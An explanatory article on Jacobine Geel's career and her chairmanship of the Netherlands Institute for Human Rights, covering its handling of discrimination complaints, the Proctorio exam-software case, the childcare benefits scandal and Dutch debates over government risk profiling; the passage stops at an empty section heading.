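# Jacobine Geel and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights

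## Geel's career and her appointment in 2021

Jacobine Geel (born 1963) is a Dutch theologian, broadcaster and administrator who became chair of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) on 1 September 2021. She stepped back in June 2023, during an inquiry into a complaint about her conduct, and Rick Lawson has been chair since 1 September 2025. Geel is not a lawyer, and the government had to use an exception in the Institute's founding statute to appoint her.

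A national human rights institute is a public body that a state sets up by law to watch over human rights on its own territory, independently of the government. The standards for such bodies, the Paris Principles, were adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in resolution 48/134 of December 1993. They call for a broad legal mandate, members from different parts of society, adequate funding, and appointments by official act for a fixed term. Independence matters most in practice. Commissie Sorgdrager's *Samenvatting Rapport Commissie van onderzoek melding vermoeden van een misstand*, the summary of the later inquiry, explains it as freedom to investigate violations, monitor compliance, take positions and inform the public without steering from the government. The Dutch parliament tied the Institute to the UN resolution in Article 1 of Staatsblad's *Wet College voor de rechten van de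 mens* (2011), and Article 4 guarantees its independence. The Institute opened in 2012. Two years later it gained "A-status", the accreditation that lets it participate fully in meetings of the UN Human Rights Council, according to College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Jaarverslag 2021* (2022). The Institute gives advice and also rules on individual complaints of discrimination.

### Theology, radio and television

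Geel studied theology at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. *Een ‘spannende vrouw’*, a magazine profile by Van Hintum (2014), gives the fullest account of what she did next. She worked as a pastor at the Dominicuskerk and as a minister to an ecumenical congregation in Kortenhoef, and in 1996 she was the first winner of the Sermon of the Year prize from the newspaper *Trouw*. She got into broadcasting through *Mara*, a feminist theological magazine, where she met Trudy Klijn. Klijn needed an editor for a book programme on the radio station of IKON, an ecumenical broadcaster.

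Geel presented radio programmes from 1991 to 1999 and reached a wider public in 1999 with a television programme called *Geel*. Her later television programmes included *Heilig vuur*, *Het hoogste woord* and *Schepper & Co*, a programme on religion and outlook on life that she presented for the broadcaster NCRV from 2004, according to the agency Speakers Academy. She was still presenting for its successor, KRO-NCRV, when she chaired the Institute. From 2003 to 2011 she also wrote a column for the newspaper *Algemeen Dagblad*.

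Jeroen van Leeuwen, a former editor-in-chief of *Schepper & Co*, told Van Hintum that Geel had clear ideas about the programme's content and that the arguments over it were direct and hard. He thought she wanted work where she could change something, and that television was too fleeting for that. By then she had been combining television with chairmanships for years.

### The citizens' forum on the electoral system

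Geel's most prominent early chairmanship began in January 2006. Alexander Pechtold, the minister for government reform, set up a citizens' forum (Burgerforum Kiesstelsel) after the usual political routes to reform had failed. Its 140 voters were to study electoral systems and recommend the best one for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. No Dutch government had tried such a forum at national level before, according to Ten Heuvelhof and Van Twist in *Het Burgerforum Kiesstelsel als ‘critical case’*. Profiles of Geel date her chairmanship to either 2005–06 or 2006–07, but Pechtold's decree, the *Instellingsbesluit Burgerforum Kiesstelsel* (Staatscourant, 2006), is dated 17 January 2006. It names her as chair and excludes the chair from membership, so she led the deliberations but was not one of the 140 who decided on the recommendation.

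Pechtold's officials wanted an outsider as chair. According to the official process report by Burgerforum Kiesstelsel (2006), the chair had to withstand attempts to influence or discredit the forum and be able to handle the media. Preferably, she would have no past involvement in the electoral debate and no strong political leaning. Geel's duties included supervising the selection of members, chairing the meetings, giving the secretariat general direction and staying in contact with the minister, politicians and the press.

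The minister wrote to 50,000 voters, and a lottery among those willing to take part selected 70 men and 70 women. They met over ten weekends between March and November 2006, following a model from British Columbia, Canada. Two specialists in electoral systems taught them during the first three weekends. In early summer the members heard other people's views at eighteen public debates, which drew 740 visitors in total. Geel moderated the first debate, in Amsterdam. The members made their decisions over the last four weekends.

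The members set their own voting rules. When there were several options, they dropped the least popular one after each round until one had an absolute majority, and then they voted between the winner and the existing system. Keeping the existing system required a two-thirds majority, so the rules favoured change. This did not affect the outcome, since the winning proposal beat its last rival by 102 votes to 21 and the unaltered existing system by 114 to 16.

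The forum proposed a modest change to proportional representation. A Dutch voter has to choose a candidate from a party's list, and the order of the list mostly decides who gets in. The forum wanted to let voters choose either a party or a person. Each party's seats would then be split in the same proportion as its party votes and personal votes. The party seats would go to candidates in list order, and the personal seats to the remaining candidates with the most personal votes, with no minimum number of votes required. For example, if a party won ten seats and 60 percent of its supporters voted for the party, the first six names on the list would get in, and the other four seats would be filled by personal votes. The forum also wanted a formula for leftover seats that was less favourable to large parties.

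Geel presented the advice to the cabinet on 14 December 2006. Four days later the Minister voor Bestuurlijke Vernieuwing en Koninkrijksrelaties (2006) told parliament that, as a caretaker, the cabinet would take no position on it. The next cabinet rejected the advice in April 2008, in Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2008). It saw a contradiction in the plan, because the forum relied on parties to put together capable and balanced groups of members, yet would let a few personal votes overturn a party's ranking of its candidates. The cabinet also feared that candidates would campaign against colleagues on their own list, and doubted that a new voting system would restore trust in politics.

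*How are citizen assemblies perceived and received*, a comparison with two Canadian assemblies, describes the Dutch recommendation as "mostly ignored". The proposal nevertheless came back in a later draft bill, the *Wetsvoorstel Burgerforum kiesstelsel*, and Hoetink, Otjes and colleagues (2025) gave it a chapter in a policy paper for the Montesquieu Institute.

The forum's failure is weak evidence of how well Geel chaired it. Its secretary, Jan van Schagen, credited her with keeping the members enthusiastic to the end and seeing clearly what the group needed. He was a close colleague, and he wrote before the outside evaluation. But the cabinet, which rejected the forum's advice, also praised the members for reaching a full proposal, largely in agreement, on a subject most of them had known almost nothing about.

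### A party committee, mental health care and compensation

In 2011 and 2012 Geel was the independent chair of "New Words, New Images", a committee of the Christian Democrats (CDA) that was to restate the party's message in fresh language. Geel introduced the term "compassion", which the party soon dropped, Van Hintum writes. The party did not take up the committee's report, the second time this had happened with an advisory report Geel delivered. Herman Wijffels, a former head of Rabobank who had known her for some fifteen years, thought the report excellent and blamed its reception on the party's drift to the right.

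In September 2013 Geel took an executive post, succeeding Marleen Barth as chair of GGZ Nederland, the trade association for mental health and addiction care. The sector had to manage with fewer beds and rely more on patients' own strength, and its institutions had conflicting interests in how to do so. Roel Verheul, who sat on the selection committee, said Geel could explain complicated things convincingly, which the sector needed at a time when the public did not automatically trust it. He also valued her easy access to politicians in The Hague.

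She again came from outside the profession, and Aartjan Beekman, who chaired the psychiatrists' association, had reservations because nobody in the field knew her. He soon dropped them, impressed by her natural authority and how quickly she mastered the important files, but he did not yet consider her a leader of the sector and hoped she would sometimes bang her fist on the table. Lodewijk Dros, a friend from her student days, said she was less good at dealing with less able people, but could unite good people and get a great deal done with them. These judgments date from her first year in the job, and much of the praise and criticism comes from friends and allies, so they are better evidence of why people hired her than of how she managed.

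Geel's arguments are clearest in *President of the GGZ Jacobine Geel* (De Jong, 2021), an interview from near the end of her time there. In the first winter of the coronavirus pandemic, psychiatrists were telling her that young people with no history of illness were arriving at crisis centres. She thought many of the restrictions had been too generic for the young, and she objected that meetings about health care dealt only with hospitals and intensive-care beds. A longer-standing complaint was that governments had cut other kinds of social support, leaving the family doctor as the only way to get help, so ordinary troubles ended up as medical ones. By her figures, about a million people a year came to mental health care, and demand grew by four percent a year, faster than capacity. Geel wanted specialist care for those who needed it and collective answers, such as help with money or housing,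 for many of the others. Her argument concerns what a society owes its members and is close to the language of social rights, although she did not put it in those terms.

Geel held two smaller posts in the same years. From May 2014 she chaired Oikocredit Nederland, which Speakers Academy describes as an investment fund for fair finance in developing countries. She also led a committee in Tilburg that oversaw payments to people exposed to chromium-6, a carcinogen. Between 2004 and 2011 unemployed people there had been obliged to sand trains whose paint contained the substance. Skipr reported that the city and the national railway company, NS, agreed on a scheme under which about 800 people could each claim 7,000 euros, and those who had fallen ill a further 5,000 to 40,000 euros. Geel, together with a health insurer's chief executive and a professor of administrative law, had to ensure that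 the scheme ran independently and efficiently. Of all her earlier posts, this one was closest to the Institute's work, because it concerned redress for people whom public bodies had harmed.

### The appointment and the exemption

The chair of the Institute is one of its nine to twelve board members, and the procedure for choosing them somewhat limits the government's influence. The 2011 Act requires the Institute to advertise vacancies and publish the selection procedure. A separate Advisory Council then advises the minister on whom to appoint. Its members include the National Ombudsman, the head of the data protection authority and the chair of the Council for the Judiciary, alongside people from civil society, employers' and workers' organisations and universities. The Advisory Council needs the Institute's agreement and must weigh expertise, independence and diversity. The minister nominates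 a candidate, who is then appointed by royal decree. The Act gave this task to the minister of security and justice, but by 2023 the minister for legal protection was responsible for it, according to an answer to questions from the Tweede Kamer.

Under Article 14, the chair and one of the two vice-chairs must also meet the legal requirements for appointment as a judicial officer, meaning a judge or public prosecutor. The government may exempt only the chair, and only "in special cases", which the article does not define. The Institute's leadership therefore always includes at least one person with judicial qualifications.

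Geel received the exemption. *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen*, a column by Verburgt (2022), mentions it without giving the reasons. The column attacks the Institute's power to rule on discrimination, and Geel's appointment is a side issue, but it contains a good argument for a chair from outside the law. Verburgt, himself a lawyer, found the rest of the board one-sided because all of them were lawyers, most had doctorates, and nearly all came from universities, legal practice, government or advocacy groups. He argued that human rights may take a legal form, but people encounter them in workplaces and schools, where lawyers' reasoning can look abstract. He considered legal training defensible for the rulings but unnecessary for the Institute's other work.

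He exaggerated a little. The biographies that the College voor de Rechten van de Mens published for 2021 show that one of the eight other board members, Yvonne Donders, had studied international relations, although she was by then a professor of international human rights. But he was broadly right, and the board had so much legal expertise that one more lawyer would have added little. Verburgt also noted that every board member except the chair took turns hearing discrimination cases. That removes the most obvious objection to Geel, that someone without legal training would be judging people's legal claims.

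The better objection concerns the chair's authority over colleagues. According to Commissie Sorgdrager, the chair divides the work among the board members, appoints the staff, can reprimand a board member and decides when a vote has tied twice. The disciplinary powers come from the statute that governs judges, and the committee found the legal basis of the chair's position unclear. Someone who has to use such powers over a board of jurists, each protective of their own independence, has good reason to want legal training or a very good adviser. Geel's earlier successes are also an imperfect guide to this part of the job. At the citizens' forum she had brought 140 people to a shared conclusion, but they were volunteers serving for only ten weekends, and she was not their superior.

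A law degree would probably not have been enough. The same committee found that board members had worked badly together for years, under more than one chair, and that relations with the staff were strained well before 2021. It also concluded that the Advisory Council and the selection committee had not told the new chair enough about the state of the organisation.

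## How the Institute judges discrimination complaints

Ruling on discrimination complaints is one of the Institute's eight legal tasks, according to the 2021 annual report of the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. The others are researching human rights, reporting on how well the Netherlands respects them, advising the government and parliament on legislation, informing the public, promoting human rights education, working with other organisations, and urging the government to ratify treaties and comply with them. Article 3 of the statute, in Staatsblad, lists nine items and includes rulings under research. In practice, ruling on complaints is a separate task, because it is the only one in which the Institute acts much like a court. The Institute inherited it from the Equal Treatment Commission, which had handled individual complaints since 1994 and ceased to exist when the Institute opened,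 according to an evaluation of the statute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022).

### From request to ruling

Anyone who believes they have suffered discrimination may ask the Institute for a ruling. Article 10 gives the same right to works councils, to associations and foundations that defend a protected group, and to anyone who has to decide a dispute about discrimination. An organisation may also ask about its own conduct, and the Institute can open an investigation without a request if it suspects systematic discrimination.

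A complaint has to involve both a ground and an area of life that the law covers. The grounds are race, sex, nationality, civil status, sexual orientation, political conviction, religion or belief, age, disability or chronic illness, working hours, and type of contract (permanent or temporary). Race includes skin colour, descent, and national or ethnic origin. The areas are work and the supply of goods and services, which include education, housing, health care, transport and banking. Not every ground applies in every area, because parliament spread the rules over several acts. The act on age, for instance, covers only work. In its *Evaluatie gelijkebehandelingswetgeving 2017-2022* (2023), the Institute argued for merging the acts, partly because victims and employers have trouble finding out which rules apply to them.

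The Institute drops a request if it is manifestly unfounded, if too little is at stake, or if too much time has passed. Otherwise it investigates, and it can demand information and documents from anyone, with exceptions for national security and professional secrecy. One or more board members then hear both sides. In a 2021 hearing that more than 170 people followed online, the parents of a gifted child argued that giftedness was a disability and that the school should have adapted to it. The Institute found that giftedness was not a disability, so the complaint failed.

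A complainant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination. The other side must then prove that there was none, and loses if it cannot. This shifted burden of proof is very important because complainants seldom know why an employer turned them down or how a computer system assessed them. It does not apply to complaints about working hours.

Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic, for example when a landlord turns away tenants because of their origin. The general equal-treatment act forbids this unless the act itself contains a specific exception. Indirect discrimination is a seemingly neutral rule or practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A minimum height for a job, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men. The board members first establish whether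 the rule particularly disadvantages the group. If it does, the respondent has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. An employer might defend the height rule on grounds of safety, but would lose if adjustable equipment solved the problem just as well. Respondents can also justify direct discrimination in this way if it is based on age, working hours or a temporary contract.

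The Institute publishes its ruling in writing, with reasons and sometimes with recommendations. Verburgt points out that it names the respondent but keeps the complainant anonymous. It cannot impose a fine or award damages, according to Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, and neither side can appeal. The Institute may reopen a case only in exceptional circumstances, when new facts come up that could change the result. Article 13 allows it to ask a court to forbid the conduct or order the respondent to undo the consequences, unless the victim objects. Verburgt writes that in practice the Institute does not use this power and instead asks respondents afterwards what measures they have taken.

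In 2021 the Institute received 739 requests, 78 percent more than in 2017, and issued 156 rulings. It found discrimination on at least one point in 34 percent of them. (A table in the annual report lists 45 such rulings and 103 without discrimination, which does not add up to 156. The percentages fit 53 rulings with discrimination.) Of the organisations found to have discriminated, 88 percent took measures, up from 78 percent the year before, although the 88 percent covers follow-up from September 2020 to August 2021. Some measures helped one person, such as admitting a boy to a course that had refused him, and others were structural, such as a change of policy or a new complaints procedure. In her foreword Geel, who had been chair for the last four months of 2021, cited the 88 percent to argue that reporting discrimination is worthwhile.

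The Institute sent out only 4 percent of its rulings within its target of six months from the request, down from 71 percent in 2018. It blamed the pandemic and the growing number of requests.

Geel probably decided none of these cases. Verburgt's remark that the chair does not hear them is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the official documents. The statute assigns the rulings to a department within the Institute and does not require the chair to sit in it. According to the 2022 evaluation, board members "generally" both judge and work on policy, so the chair could be an exception. If Verburgt is right, Geel's colleagues made the rulings, and her role was to explain and defend them in public.

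### Government acts outside the Institute's reach

The Institute dismissed 42 percent of the requests it closed in 2021 as manifestly unfounded, and the great majority of those concerned government actions that it has no power to judge. This limit comes from the equal-treatment acts, to which Article 10 of the Institute's statute refers. These acts apply to the government mainly when it employs people or offers goods and services as a business would. They do not apply when it uses powers that only a government has, such as when the police keep order, a city decides on a permit or the tax authority collects tax. Dutch lawyers call this unilateral government action (*eenzijdig overheidshandelen*). In 2021 the same limit applied to opponents of the coronavirus measures who complained of discrimination on the ground of belief.

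The general act does not contain the term. The government used it in the 1990s to explain the bill to parliament, but never made its meaning entirely clear. The government thought people already had enough protection, since administrative courts could test decisions against the constitution and the National Ombudsman could examine officials' conduct.

Article 7a of the general act makes an exception for social protection, but only for race. Social protection includes housing, social security, student finance, rent and health care allowances, and social support. Someone can therefore get a ruling on whether a benefits office treated them worse because of their ethnic origin, but not on whether it did so because of their age or sex. Someone whom the police stop because of their skin colour cannot get a ruling either, since policing is not social protection. Dozens of parents in the childcare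 benefits scandal asked for rulings under this exception.

The Institute acknowledged in 2022 that people who come to it do not always understand the limit, and that European equality organisations take a different view of what such a body should be able to judge. Its 2023 evaluation gives a stronger argument, taken partly from a parliamentary inquiry. An administrative judge sees one case at a time and so cannot detect a pattern. The people who bring these cases often do not know why the authority picked them for a check, so they do not raise discrimination. The reason does not appear in the decision and may be hidden in an algorithm. On 20 March 2023, while Geel was chair, the Institute and two other national anti-discrimination bodies asked the interior minister to examine whether the acts could cover unilateral government action in general.

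### The exam software case

Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU), had to take exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that uses the webcam to check that a student is present and to detect movement. It often failed to find her face and showed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". Several times it shut her out mid-exam and she had to log in again. Pocornie, who is black, suspected that her skin colour was the reason. The program put every student through the same check, so the main question in the case was whether a neutral procedure worked less well for people with dark skin.

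The university rejected her complaint. Pocornie went to the Institute on 15 July 2022 with advice from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch organisation, as reported in NL Times' *Webcam exam software “discriminatory,” doesn’t recognize darker skin tones, says student* (2022). The VU told the Institute that the supplier denied any discrimination and had commissioned an outside study that found none. The VU also thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation for her problems than her skin colour, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

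The Institute published an interim ruling on 9 December 2022, six months before Geel withdrew on 7 June 2023. Its reasons appear in a translated press release, the Human Rights Board's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie had no effective way to inspect the software, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had held that people in that position may rely on more general data. Academic research had found that face detection performs worse on people with darker skin, and both sides agreed that she had had trouble with the program several times. Together these facts were enough for a presumption of discrimination, which no one had previously established in a complaint about an algorithm.

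The university now had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. Its evidence so far was inadequate, because nobody could inspect the supplier's study and the university's own data did not properly compare Pocornie with other students. Geel called the interim ruling "an important moment in the history of our decision-making" and hoped it would encourage others to report algorithms they found suspicious. She said this would hold whatever the final ruling was. Her caution was sensible, because the presumption of discrimination rested largely on how such software performs in general.

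The Institute issued its final ruling on 17 October 2023, more than four months after Geel's withdrawal, and found against Pocornie on the main point. Login data from the university convinced the Institute that the software had not discriminated against her. Her internet connection or glasses could have caused the trouble, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). The ruling applied only to her case, and the same kind of software may still discriminate elsewhere.

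Pocornie did win on a second point, the university's handling of her complaint. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam says it did not handle the complaint "with sufficient care" and apologises. Ad Valvas, the university's independent magazine, more bluntly titled its article *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The two accounts are compatible because the Institute's earlier rulings had established a duty to handle discrimination complaints carefully, and an organisation that neglects this duty breaks equal-treatment law.

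The two rulings are consistent, since the first established a presumption of discrimination and the university later rebutted it. Still, the case took fifteen months, and the *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom drew attention to how hard algorithmic discrimination is to prove. Pocornie could establish the presumption with published research, but the outcome then depended on records that the university held. The shifted burden of proof forced the university to produce them, which it had not done adequately before, but a complainant in this position still needs someone who can check the other side's analysis.

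Another ruling on an algorithm, also made after Geel had withdrawn, concerned the dating app Breeze. Breeze itself asked for the ruling because it suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged people of non-Dutch origin or with dark skin. On 6 September 2023 the Institute announced that Breeze was allowed, and in fact obliged, to adjust the algorithm to prevent discrimination.

### Whether the Institute should judge at all

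In a September 2022 column, published before either ruling on an algorithm, Verburgt argued that the Institute should stop issuing rulings once it had dealt with the childcare benefits cases. He wrote that a complainant who wins has been through a stressful procedure and receives a ruling that binds nobody. The tax authority had promised to accept the Institute's rulings on the benefits scandal, but even then parents would get no money from the Institute and no help in getting back children whom the authorities had taken into care. He added that the respondent is publicly exposed and cannot appeal. He also feared that a ruling could interfere with a case already before a judge or a company's complaints committee.

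Verburgt's more serious objection is to the board members. They judge complaints, but they also do research and advise the government, and in those roles they are free to express their convictions. A respondent may reasonably doubt that they put those convictions aside at a hearing. A party can challenge a board member for bias, but Verburgt found this a poor safeguard because the replacement has the same double role.

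The Institute set out its view in its evaluation three months later, without naming Verburgt. It acknowledged a tension between its roles, because as a judge it applies existing law and case law, while as an adviser it sometimes wants to go further than the law on behalf of disadvantaged groups. It also acknowledged that the public may find it hard to tell the two roles apart. It chose not to separate them fully because individual cases reveal faults in legislation. After rejecting the claim about the gifted child, it recommended that the minister do more to support such children. Other cases led it to draw attention to the building rules on wheelchair access to schools and the public transport rules for people on mobility scooters. It saw no need for binding rulings, since more than 80 percent of respondents took steps to prevent a repetition or offered the victim some form of redress.

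Those figures count against Verburgt's claim that the rulings change little, though less strongly than the Institute suggests. The Institute collects them by asking the respondents, and it counts an apology as a measure, just like a new policy. There are some fifty findings of discrimination a year, so five organisations can move the percentage by ten points. KWINK Groep, a research firm the government hired to evaluate the Institute, also found that over three-quarters of these rulings led to measures, and judged that the Institute handled cases carefully. In the interior minister's response, *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens*, Rijkaart (2025) adds that some themes had been coming back in rulings for years and that the Institute persistently missed its target times. To settle the question, an outsider would have to visit a sample of respondents a year or two later,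 check whether the measures were still in place and what the complainants had gained, and compare the results with those of similar court cases.

The lack of an appeal is harder to assess, because nobody outside the Institute routinely reviews its reasoning. The Institute received eleven complaints about the content of rulings in 2021 and upheld two, both over clerical errors, but its procedure does not allow complaints about the reasoning. Disputes that later reached a judge, who does not have to follow the ruling, would provide a better measure. If judges regularly disagreed with the Institute on the same facts, the case for an appeal would be strong.

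There is little sign that board members favour complainants. They found discrimination in 46 percent of rulings in 2019, 40 percent in 2020 and 34 percent in 2021, and Verburgt conceded that they do not side with everyone who complains. But these percentages depend heavily on which cases reach a ruling. The rate fell in 2021 partly because nearly all of a batch of complaints about face masks failed, and partly because the Institute decided to rule on doubtful cases that it would earlier have dismissed by letter. A more informative test would compare board members who had publicly taken a position on a subject with colleagues who had not.

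Even if that comparison found no difference, respondents could still reasonably object to a judge who campaigns on the same subject, and Verburgt has the stronger argument on this point. But the Institute need not stop judging, because it could assign judging and campaigning to different board members. The later inquiry under Sorgdrager advised it to separate the two tasks.

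## The childcare benefits scandal and the dispute over risk profiling

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance and settles the final amount afterwards. In the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the department wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, checked them harshly and imposed heavy consequences for small mistakes. A parliamentary committee called this "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The committee left open whether the harsh approach had hit everyone equally, according to the Institute's preliminary inquiry, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022). Dozens of parents put that question to the Institute.

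### How risk profiling entered the benefits system

In early 2013 there was an outcry over criminal groups that had used false addresses to obtain Dutch benefits, in what the media called the "Bulgarian fraud". In May the state secretary for finance announced nine measures, including stopping advance payments to applicants with a raised fraud risk and having municipalities make more use of risk profiles. A new law on social security fraud also took effect that year. The Council of State had advised the government to keep the word "fraud" for deliberate deceit, but the government also applied it to people who were merely at fault for not supplying information. This history comes from *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), an advisory body the government set up in 2022.

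Risk profiling means selecting people for checks because they have characteristics thought to predict fraud or rule-breaking. The benefits department used a computer model to pick out applications for an official to review by hand. The model selected people on low incomes, single people and people with another nationality relatively often. Parents also came under suspicion in other ways. Officials asked for data on nationality in some fraud investigations, and the department worked on the principle "high benefit, high risk", which directed suspicion at the poorest parents because they were entitled to the largest allowances. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the department used applicants' nationality, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority for handling personal data in a discriminatory and unlawful way.

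### The Institute's inquiry

The first parents asked for a ruling in December 2020. They had little or no access to their files, so they could hardly show why the department had picked them. The Institute could demand the data. In the spring of 2021, some months before Geel became chair, it decided to investigate the department's methods as a whole before ruling on any individual complaint.

The department supplied the first set of data that summer, and another part of the tax authority supplied more in February 2022. The Institute's researchers had to work on the department's premises, using its laptops and software. Outside experts in statistics and equal-treatment law read the draft. The department checked the description of the benefits system and reviewed the code behind the analysis, but did not see how the Institute interpreted the results. Both sides learned the conclusions on the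 day of publication, 15 September 2022.

The inquiry compared recipients of foreign origin with recipients of Dutch origin in 2014 and 2018. It looked at how often the department selected people for checks, how often it accused them of intent or gross negligence, and how often they appeared in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, the tax authority's register of fraud signals. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) gives the period as 2014–2018, but the analysis covers only those two years, and the department changed some of its methods in between.

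The department had selected parents of foreign origin for several kinds of check considerably more often than other parents. Nextens, a publisher of tax information, reported that they were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud. This ratio does not show how common suspicion was, since it would be the same if the rates were 1 and 8 percent or 10 and 80 percent. It is still better evidence than an earlier finding by Statistics Netherlands that nearly half of the recognised victims were born abroad, because it compares those who got into trouble with other recipients of the same allowance.

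### What the figures prove about one parent

A difference between groups creates a legal presumption of discrimination, but it does not show that the department discriminated against a particular parent. If a practice particularly disadvantages people of foreign origin, European case law allows the Institute to apply that general conclusion to individual complaints, and the burden of proof shifts to the department. According to Nextens, the cabinet had wanted to avoid this.

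If the ratio of eight is correct and nothing else distinguishes the two groups, then of every eight parents of foreign origin who came under suspicion, one would have done so anyway, at the rate for parents of Dutch origin, and seven would not. The figures do not show which parent is the one. It therefore makes sense to presume discrimination in each case and let the department, which has the files, show that a particular parent was the exception, for instance because it had drawn her name at random. The figures also do not show motive, or whether a parent had made a mistake in her application. A parent of Dutch origin may have suffered just as much, but the figures do not support a presumption of discrimination in her case.

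Evidence about one person takes a different form, as in a 2016 ruling described in the inquiry report. Four men on social assistance suspected that a municipality had investigated them because of their Somali or Ethiopian origin. The municipality had looked into their address because several people on benefits were registered there, and the Institute found that origin had played no part in the investigation of three of the men. In the fourth man's file, however, an official had written that some Somalis drew Dutch benefits while living in England. The official also had reasons specific to the man, whose wife and children lived in England, but the remark tied his origin directly to the decision to investigate further.

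According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the Institute has handled dozens of the parents' cases since 2023 and has issued rulings on direct and indirect discrimination. The inquiry dates from Geel's time as chair, but she withdrew in June 2023, so most of the work on these cases probably came after her.

### Geel on prejudice and unawareness

Geel presented the inquiry's outcome as clear. Nextens quoted the conclusion that the department's way of working "particularly affected persons of foreign origin", which closely follows the legal definition of indirect discrimination. Nextens itself wrote that the tax authority had discriminated, which is a stronger claim than a presumption of discrimination.

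Geel had given her own explanation of the affair months earlier, before the results of the inquiry were out. In her foreword to the Institute's 2021 annual report, published in May 2022, she wrote that the affair had made it more than clear that prejudices have deep roots in Dutch society. She argued that everyone, from the government to individual citizens, had to become aware of these prejudices and then learn to recognise them in behaviour and policy. She welcomed the cabinet's request for a programme to raise awareness in the agencies that carry out policy. The Institute responded with *Vooroordelen Voorbij* ("Beyond Prejudice"), a programme of research, training and public information that was to run from 2022 to 2024.

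At a hearing of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, on 14 February 2022, Geel was asked why discrimination persisted although the law forbade it (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar gesprek*, 2022). She answered that hardly anyone wants to discriminate. She said that people who act out of malice were by far the smallest group, and that the usual causes were unawareness, ignorance and sometimes indifference. She also said that moral outrage could get in the way, because it turned the discussion to political correctness and away from what the law forbids. She thought that plain knowledge of the rules would often help more.

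The evidence for this was thin. Jan-Peter Loof, the vice-chair, told the senators that the Institute had done no large-scale research and relied on what respondents told it at hearings. Respondents have an obvious reason to plead ignorance. Most of the examples also involved employers and shopkeepers, who may not know the law on pregnancy or disability, but such ignorance is less plausible in a tax authority with its own lawyers.

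Geel argued that lawmakers should look at how a scheme works in practice as well as at its design, and at its cumulative effect as well as its effect on individuals. She cited the benefits affair as the case that had made the difference clear. Later in the hearing she said that discrimination might be impossible to prove in any one of fifty similar complaints, but that fifty of them meant something was wrong. This argument explains the scandal better than her foreword does. Awareness training might have stopped an official from asking for a list of nationalities, but it would have done little about a rule such as "high benefit, high risk", which can do damage even when the people applying it have no prejudice.

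Geel said little specifically about algorithms. Her foreword does not mention them, and her clearest statement on the subject is her comment on the exam software case. The Institute published a great deal about them, but before her appointment it had already made digitalisation a priority, in a plan adopted at the end of 2019, and published its advice on algorithmic decisions by government, in January 2021.

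### Four positions on risk profiling by government

In 2022 the Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, found that government agencies could not guarantee zero discrimination when they used profiles. The dispute since then has been over what should follow from this finding.

The State Commission wants the government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling and to limit its further spread. It says agencies should instead check people at random or check everyone. If the government still considers profiling necessary, it would have to show publicly that the profiling is necessary and proportionate and has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. A central supervisor would have to test profiles independently. The best argument for this is that the effects accumulate. Each agency assesses only its own profile and may find it acceptable, while the same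 people are checked by one agency after another. The Commission does not object to collecting data on origin to detect inequality, if people consent.

In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban in law enforcement, social security and migration on any system that estimates how likely people are to break a rule. The ban would cover simple rules as well as data-driven models, even if a human being takes the final decision. Amnesty wants agencies to stop using such systems at once, without waiting for legislation. Its demand covers fewer policy areas than the State Commission's, but allows no exceptions within them. Amnesty's best argument is that nobody has a reliable record of who commits fraud. Agencies know only whom they have caught, which depends on whom they checked, and their records may count honest mistakes as fraud. Inspectors who follow a model built on such records return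 to the same groups and find more violations there, which then seem to confirm the model.

Two members of the Tweede Kamer, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, would rather regulate profiling. Their proposed framework law, *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, would require agencies to test profiling algorithms both qualitatively and statistically, publish the results in a public register and mention them in letters to the people affected. The bill rules out machine learning for enforcement, because an agency has to be able to explain in ordinary language why it selected someone. The two members argue that the European AI Act leaves a gap because it does not cover systems that only apply rules written by people, although such rules can discriminate just as badly. A 2025 inventory by the ministries identified 357 algorithms, of which only 13 counted as high-risk under the act, while another 247 had a significant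 effect on citizens.

The Institute accepts risk profiling only under strict conditions. It published an assessment framework, *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen*, in 2021 and a revised version in 2025, two years after Geel stepped back. An agency must first establish whether a profile distinguishes directly or indirectly by race or nationality, then justify any such distinction. Direct distinction by race is always forbidden, and the requirements for justifying indirect distinction are very strict. Agencies must also test their criteria systematically, monitor the effects and guard against prejudice among their own staff. The framework is not binding, and in November 2025 the Institute asked for legislation and binding supervision. In March 2026 the interior minister announced a bill to bring unilateral government action under the general equal-treatment act, three years after the Institute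 and two other bodies raised the matter.

### Whether profiling works well enough

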